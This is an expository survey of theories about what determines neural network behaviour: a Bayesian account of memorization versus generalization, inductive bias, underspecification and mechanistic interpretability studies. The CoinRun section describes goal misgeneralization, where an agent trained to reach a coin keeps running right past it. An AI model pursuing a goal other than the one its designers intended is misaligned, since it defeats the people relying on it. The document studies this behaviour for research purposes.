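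On all three tasks, the networks soon behaved like one predictor, the other, or a mixture of both. Networks trained on few tasks resembled the memorizing predictor and networks trained on many resembled the generalizing one, a change known as the task-diversity threshold. At intermediate diversity, a network first resembled the generalizing predictor and later moved toward the memorizing one, so its performance on new tasks got worse with further training. This is called transient generalization. Other researchers had already described both effects, but they are puzzling given the training task alone. The memorizing predictor almost always has the lower loss on the training data, so minimizing the loss would not explain why a network generalizes first.

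### The formula

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it were a Bayesian choice between two hypotheses, with the data as evidence and a prior that favors simplicity. They model the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictions:

output = *w* × memorizing prediction + (1 − *w*) × generalizing prediction

The weight *w* is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where η is the logarithm of the odds in favor of the memorizing predictor after N steps of training on D tasks:

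η(N,D) = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL(D) is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training data minus the memorizing predictor's, so it measures how much better the memorizing predictor fits. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain this much evidence for the memorizing predictor from each example, on average, so its total evidence would grow in proportion to N. Neural networks use examples less efficiently. Their loss typically falls as a power of the amount of training, with diminishing gains, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with an effective amount of training, γN^(1−α). A larger α makes the returns diminish faster, and γ sets the scale.

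The last term penalizes the memorizing predictor for being more complex. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. The assumed prior probability of each predictor is proportional to 2^(−K^β), so β controls how heavily complexity counts against it. The notation ΔK(D)^β means the difference between the predictors' complexities after each is raised to the power β, multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2.

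No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore wrote each predictor as a short program, compressed it and any data it needed with four standard compression programs, and used the size of the smallest resulting file. The memorizing predictor's file includes the table of urns and grows with D. The generalizing predictor needs no table, so its file stays the same size.

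To illustrate how the terms interact, let α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.02 and the complexity term be 4, all invented values. The evidence is then 0.02√N. The last column applies the resulting weights to the earlier example with six red balls out of ten.

| Training steps, N | Evidence | η | Weight of memorizing predictor | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
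| 90,000 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The predictors are level at 40,000 steps. If the complexity term doubles to 8, the evidence has to double too. That takes four times as much training, so the crossover moves to 160,000 steps. Halving ΔL has the same effect.

This tradeoff between loss and complexity explains both puzzles. Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler, generalizing predictor dominates. As evidence accumulates, the complexity penalty stays fixed, so the memorizing predictor eventually overtakes the generalizing one. This is why generalization is transient. Adding urns lengthens the table that the memorizing predictor needs. With enough urns, the two predictors also give nearly the same answers, which makes ΔL small. Both effects delay the crossover, and if it would come after training ends, the network generalizes throughout training.

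### How well it fits

To test the formula, Wurgaft and colleagues drew 72 maps, each for one combination of task, network width, prompt length and number of dimensions (the number of colors, in the urn problem). Each map has the amount of training on one axis and task diversity on the other, and covers eleven training runs. For each map, they fitted the formula's three free parameters, α, β and γ, to the networks' outputs on 80 percent of the grid, and kept the other 20 percent to check the fit.

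The formula's predictions matched the networks' outputs very closely. In regression, they accounted for an average of 97 percent of the variance in the outputs. In classification the mean agreement was 0.92, and in balls and urns the mean rank correlation was 0.97. The researchers also measured where each network's outputs lay between the two predictors, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure correlated with the predicted weights at 0.98 or 0.99 on every task, even though the researchers had not fitted the formula to it.

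The formula uses only three parameters for all this data. An earlier method, which estimated the mixture separately at every grid point, would have needed more than 900 numbers for many of the maps. All three parameters were necessary. Without α, the formula predicted memorization much too early, and without β, it penalized complexity far too heavily.

Still, the test points came from the same grids as the points used to fit the formula. They show only that the formula can fill gaps between known results, which is easier than forecasting a new kind of result.

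### Predictions drawn from the formula

The formula also predicts that, if D stays fixed, a network will move from generalizing to memorizing along an S-shaped curve when its position is plotted against N^(1−α). The networks did follow such curves, but with a constant learning rate many leveled off before reaching the memorizing predictor, which the formula implies they should reach. Gradually lowering the learning rate sometimes brought them closer to the predicted path. In one regression experiment, this worked when training began with 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, but failed with 5,000. The task was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the learning rule.

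The formula also implies that behavior should change quickly near the crossover. Wurgaft and colleagues report that it did, but they calculated the speed of change from S-curves they had already fitted to the results, so this adds little to the previous finding.

A more demanding prediction concerns how long generalization lasts. Setting η to zero gives the crossover time:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

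With the fitted values, the crossover time should grow faster than in proportion to the number of urns. To check this, 100,000 training steps were enough for up to 128 urns, but Wurgaft and colleagues used 2 million for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The crossover time did grow faster than proportionally, but the last two crossovers departed from the predicted curve. The researchers think that lowering the learning rate had lost some of its effect by then, which slowed the move toward memorization.

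The formula also led Wurgaft and colleagues to dispute a claim by Allan Raventós and colleagues, who reported a task-diversity threshold in regression in 2023. Raventós and colleagues concluded that a network above the threshold only gets closer to the generalizing predictor, however long it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance to both predictors. With 256 or 512 regression tasks, the network approached both, but it approached the memorizing predictor faster. The formula predicts this drift, but the runs ended after 100,000 steps, before any network was seen to become closer to the memorizing predictor than to the generalizing one.

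### The inner environment as a fitted number

The formula leaves out the weights, but it depends on an assumption about the learner as well as on the urn task. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks favor simple solutions, and the formula allows for generalization only because it includes a complexity term based on that assumption. Without the term, the memorizing predictor is ahead from the first step. There is independent evidence that networks do favor simple solutions.

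The strength of this preference also depends on the network. After the same training on the same tasks, wider networks memorized more than narrow ones, and the fitted value of β fell exponentially with width. The urns and the objective were identical, so β must reflect something about the network's makeup. In Simon's terms, it summarizes a limiting property. The researchers measured it from behavior, much as one could learn about the planing machine's motor by timing its reversals. Because they did not derive β from the network's design, they would have to train some examples of a very different architecture and fit the parameters again to predict how it would behave.

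Compressed file size is also an imperfect guide to what is simple for a network. In three of the classification conditions, the files for the two predictors were about the same size, but with few tasks the networks clearly tended to memorize. Recalling a few labels was apparently much easier for them than finding the matching item in the prompt and copying its label. For these three conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit by multiplying the size of the generalizing program by five. They acknowledge this limitation of their complexity measure and suggest using one that takes the architecture into account, which would bring even more of the inner environment into the formula.

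The networks were also tiny. Each represented a ball or other item with 64 numbers, and the ones that learned about urns had a single layer. The formula applies only after some initial training, when the network already resembles a mixture of the two predictors. More seriously, the researchers had to know both predictors beforehand. Nobody can write down the ideal predictor for the text of the internet, as one can for a set of urns, and a language model may resemble a mixture of far more than two predictors. Finally, the researchers fitted and checked the formula on sequences like those in training. Which predictor the network resembles matters most on unfamiliar tasks, where they observed the same general pattern but did not test the formula's numerical predictions.

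### Extensions in 2026

Later work has removed some of these restrictions. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the crossover for balls and urns with no fitted parameters. They reason that a learner must estimate about D × K proportions to memorize D urns with K colors. If it has N sequences of T balls each, its loss should be about D(K − 1)/(2NT) above that of the memorizing predictor, by a standard statistical result. It can therefore start to memorize once it has seen more balls than there are proportions. The count-and-add-one rule belongs to a family of simple rules with only K² adjustable numbers, however many urns there are. With 32 colors and 512 urns, the general rule requires 1,024 numbers and the memorized table about 16,000, so the learner acquires the general rule first.

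One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely. The data therefore explains more of the result, since the crossover depends on quantities that one can count without training a network. But Cagnetta and Christensen searched extensively for the network size, learning rate and length of training that gave the best results. Such a network is close to Simon's perfect actor, whose own limits hardly show in its behavior. Cagnetta and Christensen also concede that they have not proved that their argument about the simple rule applies to trained transformers.

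In Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, the amount of data needed to memorize grows only in proportion to the number of urns, whereas the training time in the earlier experiments grew faster. The two results are not directly comparable, because one concerns the size of a fixed dataset and the other the number of training steps. If the difference is real, part of the delay probably comes from the way networks learn. They also conclude that a network will lose its ability to handle new urns as its dataset grows, unless something restricts its size or its training. In this case, a limiting property would help the network in unfamiliar surroundings.

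Another difficulty is that two different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. Someone who is sure a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5. So does someone who thinks the coin lands heads either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time and has no idea which. But if each imagines many long series of tosses, the first person's series will all contain about half heads, while each of the second person's will contain either about 90 percent or about 10 percent.

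Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, used this idea to test networks without looking inside them. They had a trained network continue a sequence many times, feeding each output back in as the next ball, and recorded the proportions of colors in each completed sequence. These proportions indicate which urns the network in effect treats as possible. The task-diversity threshold and transient generalization both appeared again in urns, in regression and in a richer task where each item depends on the one before. For urns with a prompt of 16 balls, the threshold appeared in the beliefs recovered this way but not in a direct comparison of predictions.

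However, the recovered beliefs of a network trained on eight tasks matched neither predictor for a regression prompt unlike those in training. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network behaves differently from both predictors or their method's assumptions fail in this case. If the network behaves differently, a mixture of the two predictors would be the wrong model for some unfamiliar inputs.

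The closest extension to ordinary language models is by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, which they revised in March 2026. They worked with three models of seven to nine billion weights. Their prompts contained up to 128 questions answered in keeping with a particular personality, and they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. They also added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it toward or away from that personality, a technique called activation steering. The log-odds of an answer that fits the personality follow a familiar form:

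log-odds = *b* + γN^(1−α) + *am*

N is now the number of examples in the prompt instead of training steps, *b* reflects the model's initial tendency, and *am* is the effect of steering with strength *m*. The formula has four fitted numbers. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study. It also predicted how many examples would make the target personality the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

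This shows that a similar formula can work for a much larger model trained on real text. However, the experiments covered only choices between two alternatives, and the formula fitted average answers better than individual ones. Bigelow and colleagues estimated *b* from the model's answers, without using its training data. Their formula can therefore predict how far a given number of examples will shift the model's answers, but explaining where the model started still requires looking at the training task.

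## The view that the learner's inductive bias decides what the task leaves open

Wurgaft and colleagues could predict which of two solutions a network would learn only by assuming that networks are biased toward simple ones, and they had to fit the strength of that bias to the results. Some researchers see this as a general gap in explanations based on the training task. Many functions fit any finite set of training examples perfectly but disagree on other inputs. A trained network computes only one of these functions, so something besides the data must determine which one.

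Researchers call that something the learner's inductive bias. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave what became a standard definition of bias, which *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. This definition is so broad that the view is almost trivially true. The view becomes interesting when its supporters can say what the bias is, measure it, and use it to predict behavior that the task leaves open.

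### Two networks that fit the same example

Suppose a network receives two numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results, so its answer is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It has one training example, the input (2, 1) with the correct answer 2. Any weights that satisfy 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 fit this example perfectly. There are infinitely many such pairs, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4).

The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (2, 1), so each step of gradient descent moves the first weight twice as far as the second. If both weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio 2 to 1, and the only pair in that ratio that fits the example is (0.8, 0.4).

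In a second network, each weight is the product of two adjustable numbers. All four numbers start at 0.01, so both weights start at 0.0001. The learning rule changes each number in proportion to its partner, so each weight grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The first weight's proportional growth rate is twice the second's, because its input is 2 and the other's is 1. While the first weight grows ten-thousandfold, to about 1, the second grows a hundredfold, to about 0.01. At that point almost no error remains, and training stops near (1, 0).

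For the new input (0, 1), the first network outputs 0.4 and the second about 0, although both were trained on the same data and objective and both fitted the example. The output also depends on the starting values. If the four numbers start at 0.1 instead of 0.01, the second network ends near (0.95, 0.10) and outputs 0.10. Jamie Simon and colleagues describe a similar sensitivity in realistic networks, where the scale of the starting weights or of the output can change which class of solutions training reaches.

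### Why no bias is best for every task

Nothing in the example shows which answer is right. The second network is right if the true rule ignores the second number, and the first is right if the true weights are 0.8 and 0.4. In 1996 David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorems, which generalize this point. Averaged over every function that could have produced the data, all learners do equally well on new inputs.

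Seven yes-or-no inputs can occur in 128 combinations. If a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for 64 of them, there are 2⁶⁴ ways, about 2 × 10¹⁹, to fill in the rest that fit what it has seen. For any particular new combination, exactly half of these ways have "yes", so whatever the learner answers, it is right in half of them.

Most of the functions in the average have no pattern at all, and people rarely need to learn such functions. Jamie Simon and colleagues conclude that deep learning must depend on features common to all the datasets on which it succeeds. They mention that word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and that many images and sounds have similar statistical structure. The theorems therefore don't support an explanation based on inductive bias alone, since a bias toward simple functions helps only when the right function is simple.

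### Networks that pass the same test and differ elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the gap in the kind of networks companies use. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different networks that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution.

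They distinguish this from misleading data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any network that predicted those diagnoses as well as possible would have used it. The training task explains this mistake, so identically trained networks should all make it, whereas they can make different mistakes if the procedure is underspecified.

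D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs, varying only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested all the copies on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The figures in parentheses are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points.

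| Measure | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on photographs with very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Share of ImageNet photographs on which two copies disagree | 16% | 6% |
| Share of ObjectNet photographs on which two copies disagree | 51% | 25% |

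The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but on pixelated ones the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much. A copy's score on ordinary photographs gave little or no indication of its score on distorted ones. The researchers found a similar pattern with BERT, an earlier language model. They fine-tuned 100 versions to judge how similar two sentences are, and all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. But the versions differed in how closely their associations between professions and gender followed employment statistics, with correlations from about 0.3 to 0.7.

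These results show that the task left something open. They are weaker evidence about what settled it, because a random seed is a matter of chance. An inductive bias is a tendency, so it should show in what the copies have in common, and finding it requires a different kind of experiment.

### Counting the functions a network can compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a small network that took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no answer. There are 2¹²⁸ functions of this kind, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could compute almost all of them. Before any training, the researchers set the weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up.

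If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and all the frequent ones were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by writing a function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and checking how well it compressed. The results fitted an upper limit from information theory:

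P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

Here P(*f*) is the probability that random weights compute the function *f*, K(*f*) is the estimated complexity of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that do not depend on *f*. After training, the network made more mistakes on new inputs when the target function was more complex.

Findings about random weights may not apply to trained ones, and some other property of the network might explain its success with simple targets. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) addressed the second problem by varying the strength of the bias while keeping the task fixed. In networks that use a certain smooth function between layers, the preference for simplicity weakens as the random starting weights get larger. The researchers trained such networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other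 64, with 1,000 random starts for each condition.

Networks with ordinary starting weights did well on simple targets. Those with large starting weights also fitted the training examples perfectly but did much worse on new inputs. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ fitting functions did no better than chance, as the counting argument implies. All three did badly on very complex targets. Both kinds of network had the same architecture, data and objective, so this is probably the cleanest demonstration that the bias determines how a network generalizes.

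Even the weaker bias produced by large starting weights made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. A function's probability therefore has to roughly halve with each bit to keep the complex functions from dominating. With ordinary starting weights, the two effects nearly cancel. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of the paper, says that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions.

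Mingard and colleagues address the difference between random and trained weights by citing an earlier comparison across many datasets and architectures. Training reached particular functions about as often as drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data would. This suggests that most of the bias comes from how weights translate into functions, and less from the learning rule. But these measurements are easiest where one can list every possible input. Nobody can do that for a language model, so the claim that its bias has the same form is partly an extrapolation.

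### Preferences and prohibitions

A designer can build a bias into a network by making some functions impossible for it to compute. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is usually unnecessary and often harmful, and that it works better to use a soft bias, which favors some solutions without ruling any out.

Wilson's running example is fitting a curve to points. Allow the curve terms up to *x*¹⁵, which makes it very flexible, but add a penalty to the loss that grows with the power of each term:

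loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ*w*ⱼ², with γ > 1

If the points lie on a straight line, the penalty leads to a straight line, even though many wild curves would pass through the same points. If the points wiggle, the misfit outweighs the penalty and the fitted curve uses the higher terms. Wilson tried this on three target functions with datasets of various sizes. The penalized curve did at least as well as both a quadratic, which cannot wiggle much, and a curve with the same fifteen powers and no penalty.

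Image classifiers show the same contrast. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so moving an object should only move the network's response to it. A vision transformer has no such rule built in. Yet Wilson cites measurements in which trained vision transformers followed the rule more closely than convolutional networks did, the opposite of what the two designs alone would suggest. Convolutional networks fall short of the rule because of distortions in how they process the image.

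Wilson cites evidence that larger networks have a stronger preference for simple solutions, even though they can compute more functions, and that once trained they can be stored in less memory than smaller ones. Why this happens is still an open question. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes a related argument that, for language, soft constraints matter more in large networks than hard limits on what they can represent. It describes experiments in which artificial, linguistically "impossible" variants of English were harder for language models to learn than English.

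Different architectures seem to share many of these preferences. Jamie Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers perform similarly on images when they have the same data, computing power and training recipe. Image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. This helps explain why predictions based on the training task alone often succeed. If all the networks in a comparison have the same bias, comparing them will not reveal it, and researchers can easily credit its effects to the task.

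### The agent that learned to go right

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how the choice between equally good solutions can affect what a system appears to be trying to do. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles from left to right. They trained an agent, a network that controls the character, by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skillfully as before.

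Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a different outcome from the one its training rewarded. Going right and going to the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not explain why the agent learned one and not the other. A preference for simplicity is a plausible explanation, since going right does not require recognizing a coin, but the experiment did not measure how complex either solution was for the network.

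If that explanation is correct, the bias that helps networks generalize also caused the failure. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues on similar grounds that people should distrust simple solutions to hard problems. A problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial answer, so a trivial answer that passes the test probably relies on something superficial in the training data.

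### A network that predicted orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two bodies' masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also get from the orbits to the force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variance in the planets' positions.

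Good predictions could come from either kind of knowledge, so Vafa and colleagues designed an "inductive bias probe". They reasoned from the no-free-lunch theorems that a learner's bias shows in how it extends a few examples to many new cases. They fine-tuned the network on many small datasets in which the correct answer depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network with a bias toward Newton's mechanics should give similar answers for systems in similar physical states. The network they tested often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

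They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, then used a program to search for formulas that fit its predictions. The program found a different law for each of five random samples of solar systems, and all five laws were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which ignores distance. When the researchers gave a simpler learner the true physical quantities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

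In a further experiment, Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. On the probe, networks of all five architectures tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

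This result supports the task view as much as its rival. The networks had learned to predict the next move, and they became biased toward whatever that required. A trained network's bias therefore comes partly from its earlier task. That bias also determines how the network generalizes from a few new examples, which is one reason fine-tuning can have surprising effects. Architecture also mattered. On a simpler problem, tracking a position on a line with five places, an older design called an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating equivalent sequences alike, while the transformer scored 0.48 after the same training.

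Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that changing a network's architecture can change what it learns about orbits. In a simplified version of the task with a single planet, they varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, simple readouts of its internal activity recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but accounted for only about 90 percent of the variance in the force. With two positions, the readouts recovered the force better than the ellipse, accounting for 99.9 percent of the force's variance.

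Liu and colleagues call these a Keplerian and a Newtonian model of the world. The Keplerian network made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so it was better adapted to the training task. Not finding a law that the task did not require is therefore hardly a defect in Vafa's network. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training, but they did not test this.

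### Whether richer data close the gap

Defenders of the task view can reply that all these gaps come from poor data. In the two-weight example, one more training point can remove the disagreement. If the input (0, 1) has the answer 0, only the weights (1, 0) fit, and both networks will learn them. But adding a point at (4, 2) with the answer 4 would change nothing, because every pair of weights that fits the original point also fits this one. So new data help only if they rule out some of the weights that fit the old data.

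Mingard and colleagues use a formula that shows how far more data of the same kind will go. A function that gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of the training distribution will still fit *m* random examples with probability

(1 − ε)^*m*

A function that is wrong 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of fitting 64 training examples, and about a 0.004 percent chance of fitting 1,000. But if a function is wrong only on inputs that never occur in training, ε is zero and the function fits any number of training examples with probability 1. "Go to the right" was a function of this kind in CoinRun until Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few percent of the training levels. After that, the agents went for the coin much more reliably.

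The BiT results are a rougher test on realistic data. BiT was trained on many more images than ResNet-50, and its copies disagreed on a quarter of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with half for ResNet-50. This only partly supports the reply, because BiT was also larger and more accurate, and two networks that are both right necessarily agree. Its copies also started from the same pretrained weights, so they had less opportunity to diverge. They still disagreed about four times as often on ObjectNet as on ordinary photographs, and on ObjectNet and low-contrast pictures their accuracy varied more than that of the ResNet-50 copies.

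Liu and colleagues could compare the value of more data with that of a better design. The original orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for neighboring places. In a smaller problem of the same type, the error in this learned map followed the rule

error ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the amount of data and V the number of symbols. Doubling the data cuts the error by 55 percent, and halving the number of symbols cuts it by 60 percent. At larger scales the benefit of more data shrank considerably, while reducing the symbols from 7,000 to 128 still made a dramatic difference.

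In other cases, the decisive data arrive too late. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.2 per day with a ten-day infectious period therefore produces the same early growth as a rate of 0.35 with a four-day period. In the standard model, about 15 percent of the population is ill at the peak in the first case, and under 5 percent in the second. Data from the peak would show which is right, but the forecast is needed before then.

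The reply is correct about any situation that the data eventually cover. In other situations, an explanation of what the network does has to mention its inductive bias until somebody notices that two solutions differ and adds examples that separate them.

### Whether bias is a limiting property

Herbert Simon thought that a system's inner environment shows in its behavior when the system cannot adapt fully, as when a motor is too slow for its task. Some biases limit a network in this way. A network that can take in only two past positions cannot use the rest of the orbit, so it makes worse predictions. Wilson's hard restrictions are limiting properties in this sense.

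In the two-weight example, by contrast, both networks adapted perfectly to their one training point, and either could have represented the other's solution. Something similar could happen on Simon's beach. A pebble might lie directly between the ant and its home, with equally short ways around it on both sides. If the ant always goes left, an observer learns something about the ant that they could not have learned from the beach, although the ant has not failed at anything.

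Simon's account is not saved by choosing a larger environment that includes levels where the coin had moved. The CoinRun agent did badly in those levels, but this does not show that its bias kept it from adapting to them, because it had never trained on them. A system can fail to adapt to an environment only if some process was adapting it to that environment. When training did include such levels, the same kind of agent learned to go to the coin.

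A soft bias is therefore better seen as a third influence on behavior, alongside the demands of the environment and the limits of the system. It still belongs to what Simon called the inner environment, since it comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the learning rule. But his account does not cover cases where the inner environment shapes behavior even though the system has done everything its task required.

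## The view that behavior must be explained by internal mechanisms

The training data, the objective and the inductive bias act on a network only during training. Afterward, only the architecture and the weights determine what the network does with an input, regardless of how it got those weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look for the causes of behavior in the calculations the trained network performs.

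Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take their account of mechanistic explanation from the philosophy of science. Such an explanation identifies a system's parts, what each one does, and how their organization produces the behavior. For example, a physiologist can explain how a nerve cell fires by describing the channels that open and close in it. In a neural network, the parts may be single units or patterns of activity spread over many units. Researchers test a proposed mechanism by removing or changing a part and seeing how the output changes.

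Supporters of this view argue that a network's success at a task doesn't show how it succeeds, because many procedures can turn the same inputs into the same outputs. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare most deep learning research to behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained people entirely by stimulus and response. Psychologists turned away from behaviorism in the 1960s because it could not account for abilities such as learning a language. Davies and Khakzar also find a gap in how Hamrick and Mohamed applied Marr's levels, because Hamrick and Mohamed treated the learning rule as the algorithm. A trained network may carry out its own algorithm, which a description of the learning rule doesn't reveal.

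### Two ways of adding on a clock face

The best-known example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found that such networks arrange the numbers in a circle and had concluded that they add the angles. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Clock and described a second one, the Pizza.

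Both methods place a number *t* at the angle *wt*, where *w* sets the spacing. They give every possible answer *c* a score and choose the highest:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Clock adds the two angles. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so finding the line gives the answer.

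The extra factor in the Pizza's score is a weakness. On a 12-hour face, the correct answer to 7 + 6 scores 0.97 and the correct answer to 10 + 3 scores only 0.26, while the Clock gives both a 1. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the exact center, as is the midpoint of 10 and 4, so the Pizza cannot distinguish 9 + 3 from 10 + 4. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

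Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that differed only in attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer vary how much each item in the input contributes. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every item the same fixed weight. Both learned to add perfectly. But on each circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the Clock formula explained only 75 percent. When they reduced this network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it always failed on numbers that were certain distances apart. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, while the network with ordinary attention still got everything right.

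"The Clock and the Pizza" also varies the strength of attention gradually and finds a sharp switch between the two patterns. The paper attributes this to the Clock requiring multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which a network's other layers can easily compute.

Later work has cast doubt on the contrast. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the original networks and studied all the units belonging to a circle as a group instead of one by one. In both networks, more than 99 percent of the variance in the group's activity lay in two dimensions and formed the filled disc of the Pizza. They also trained hundreds more networks and found that those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable from those with ordinary attention. They concluded that the Clock is possible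 in theory but does not arise in practice.

Whether two networks use the same method also depends on how much detail one considers. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks to programs that carry out one search algorithm with different data structures, so that their machine code can differ greatly. They argue that all the networks researchers have examined on this task follow one abstract algorithm, which combines several rough clues about the sum to narrow down the answer.

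The best example for the first argument for studying internal mechanisms is therefore much weaker, and some researchers hold that a hard enough task determines a network's internal mechanisms as well as its behavior. But the networks' answers alone could not have shown that their methods were alike. Zhong and colleagues' claim and its correction both came from examining the networks' internal activity.

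### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker difference between networks with the same outputs. Each network draws one image by taking a pixel's position and outputting that pixel's color, so the finished image shows the network's output for every possible input. The activity of each inner unit across all the pixels also forms a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds up the image.

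One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing favorites from a set of 15. The software then produced altered copies of the networks behind the chosen images, occasionally adding new parts. The site set no target, and one line of images eventually led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy that skull. The two images are effectively identical.

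In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and there are separate units for the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only in its final output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. They found the same contrast with two other images.

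The bred skull inherited its symmetry from ancestors that were symmetric long before they looked like a skull. The cause of the difference between the two networks is harder to identify because their histories were so different. Kumar and colleagues suspect that training toward a fixed target matters more than gradient descent itself. In an earlier study, the same evolutionary software also produced bloated networks when it bred them toward a set image.

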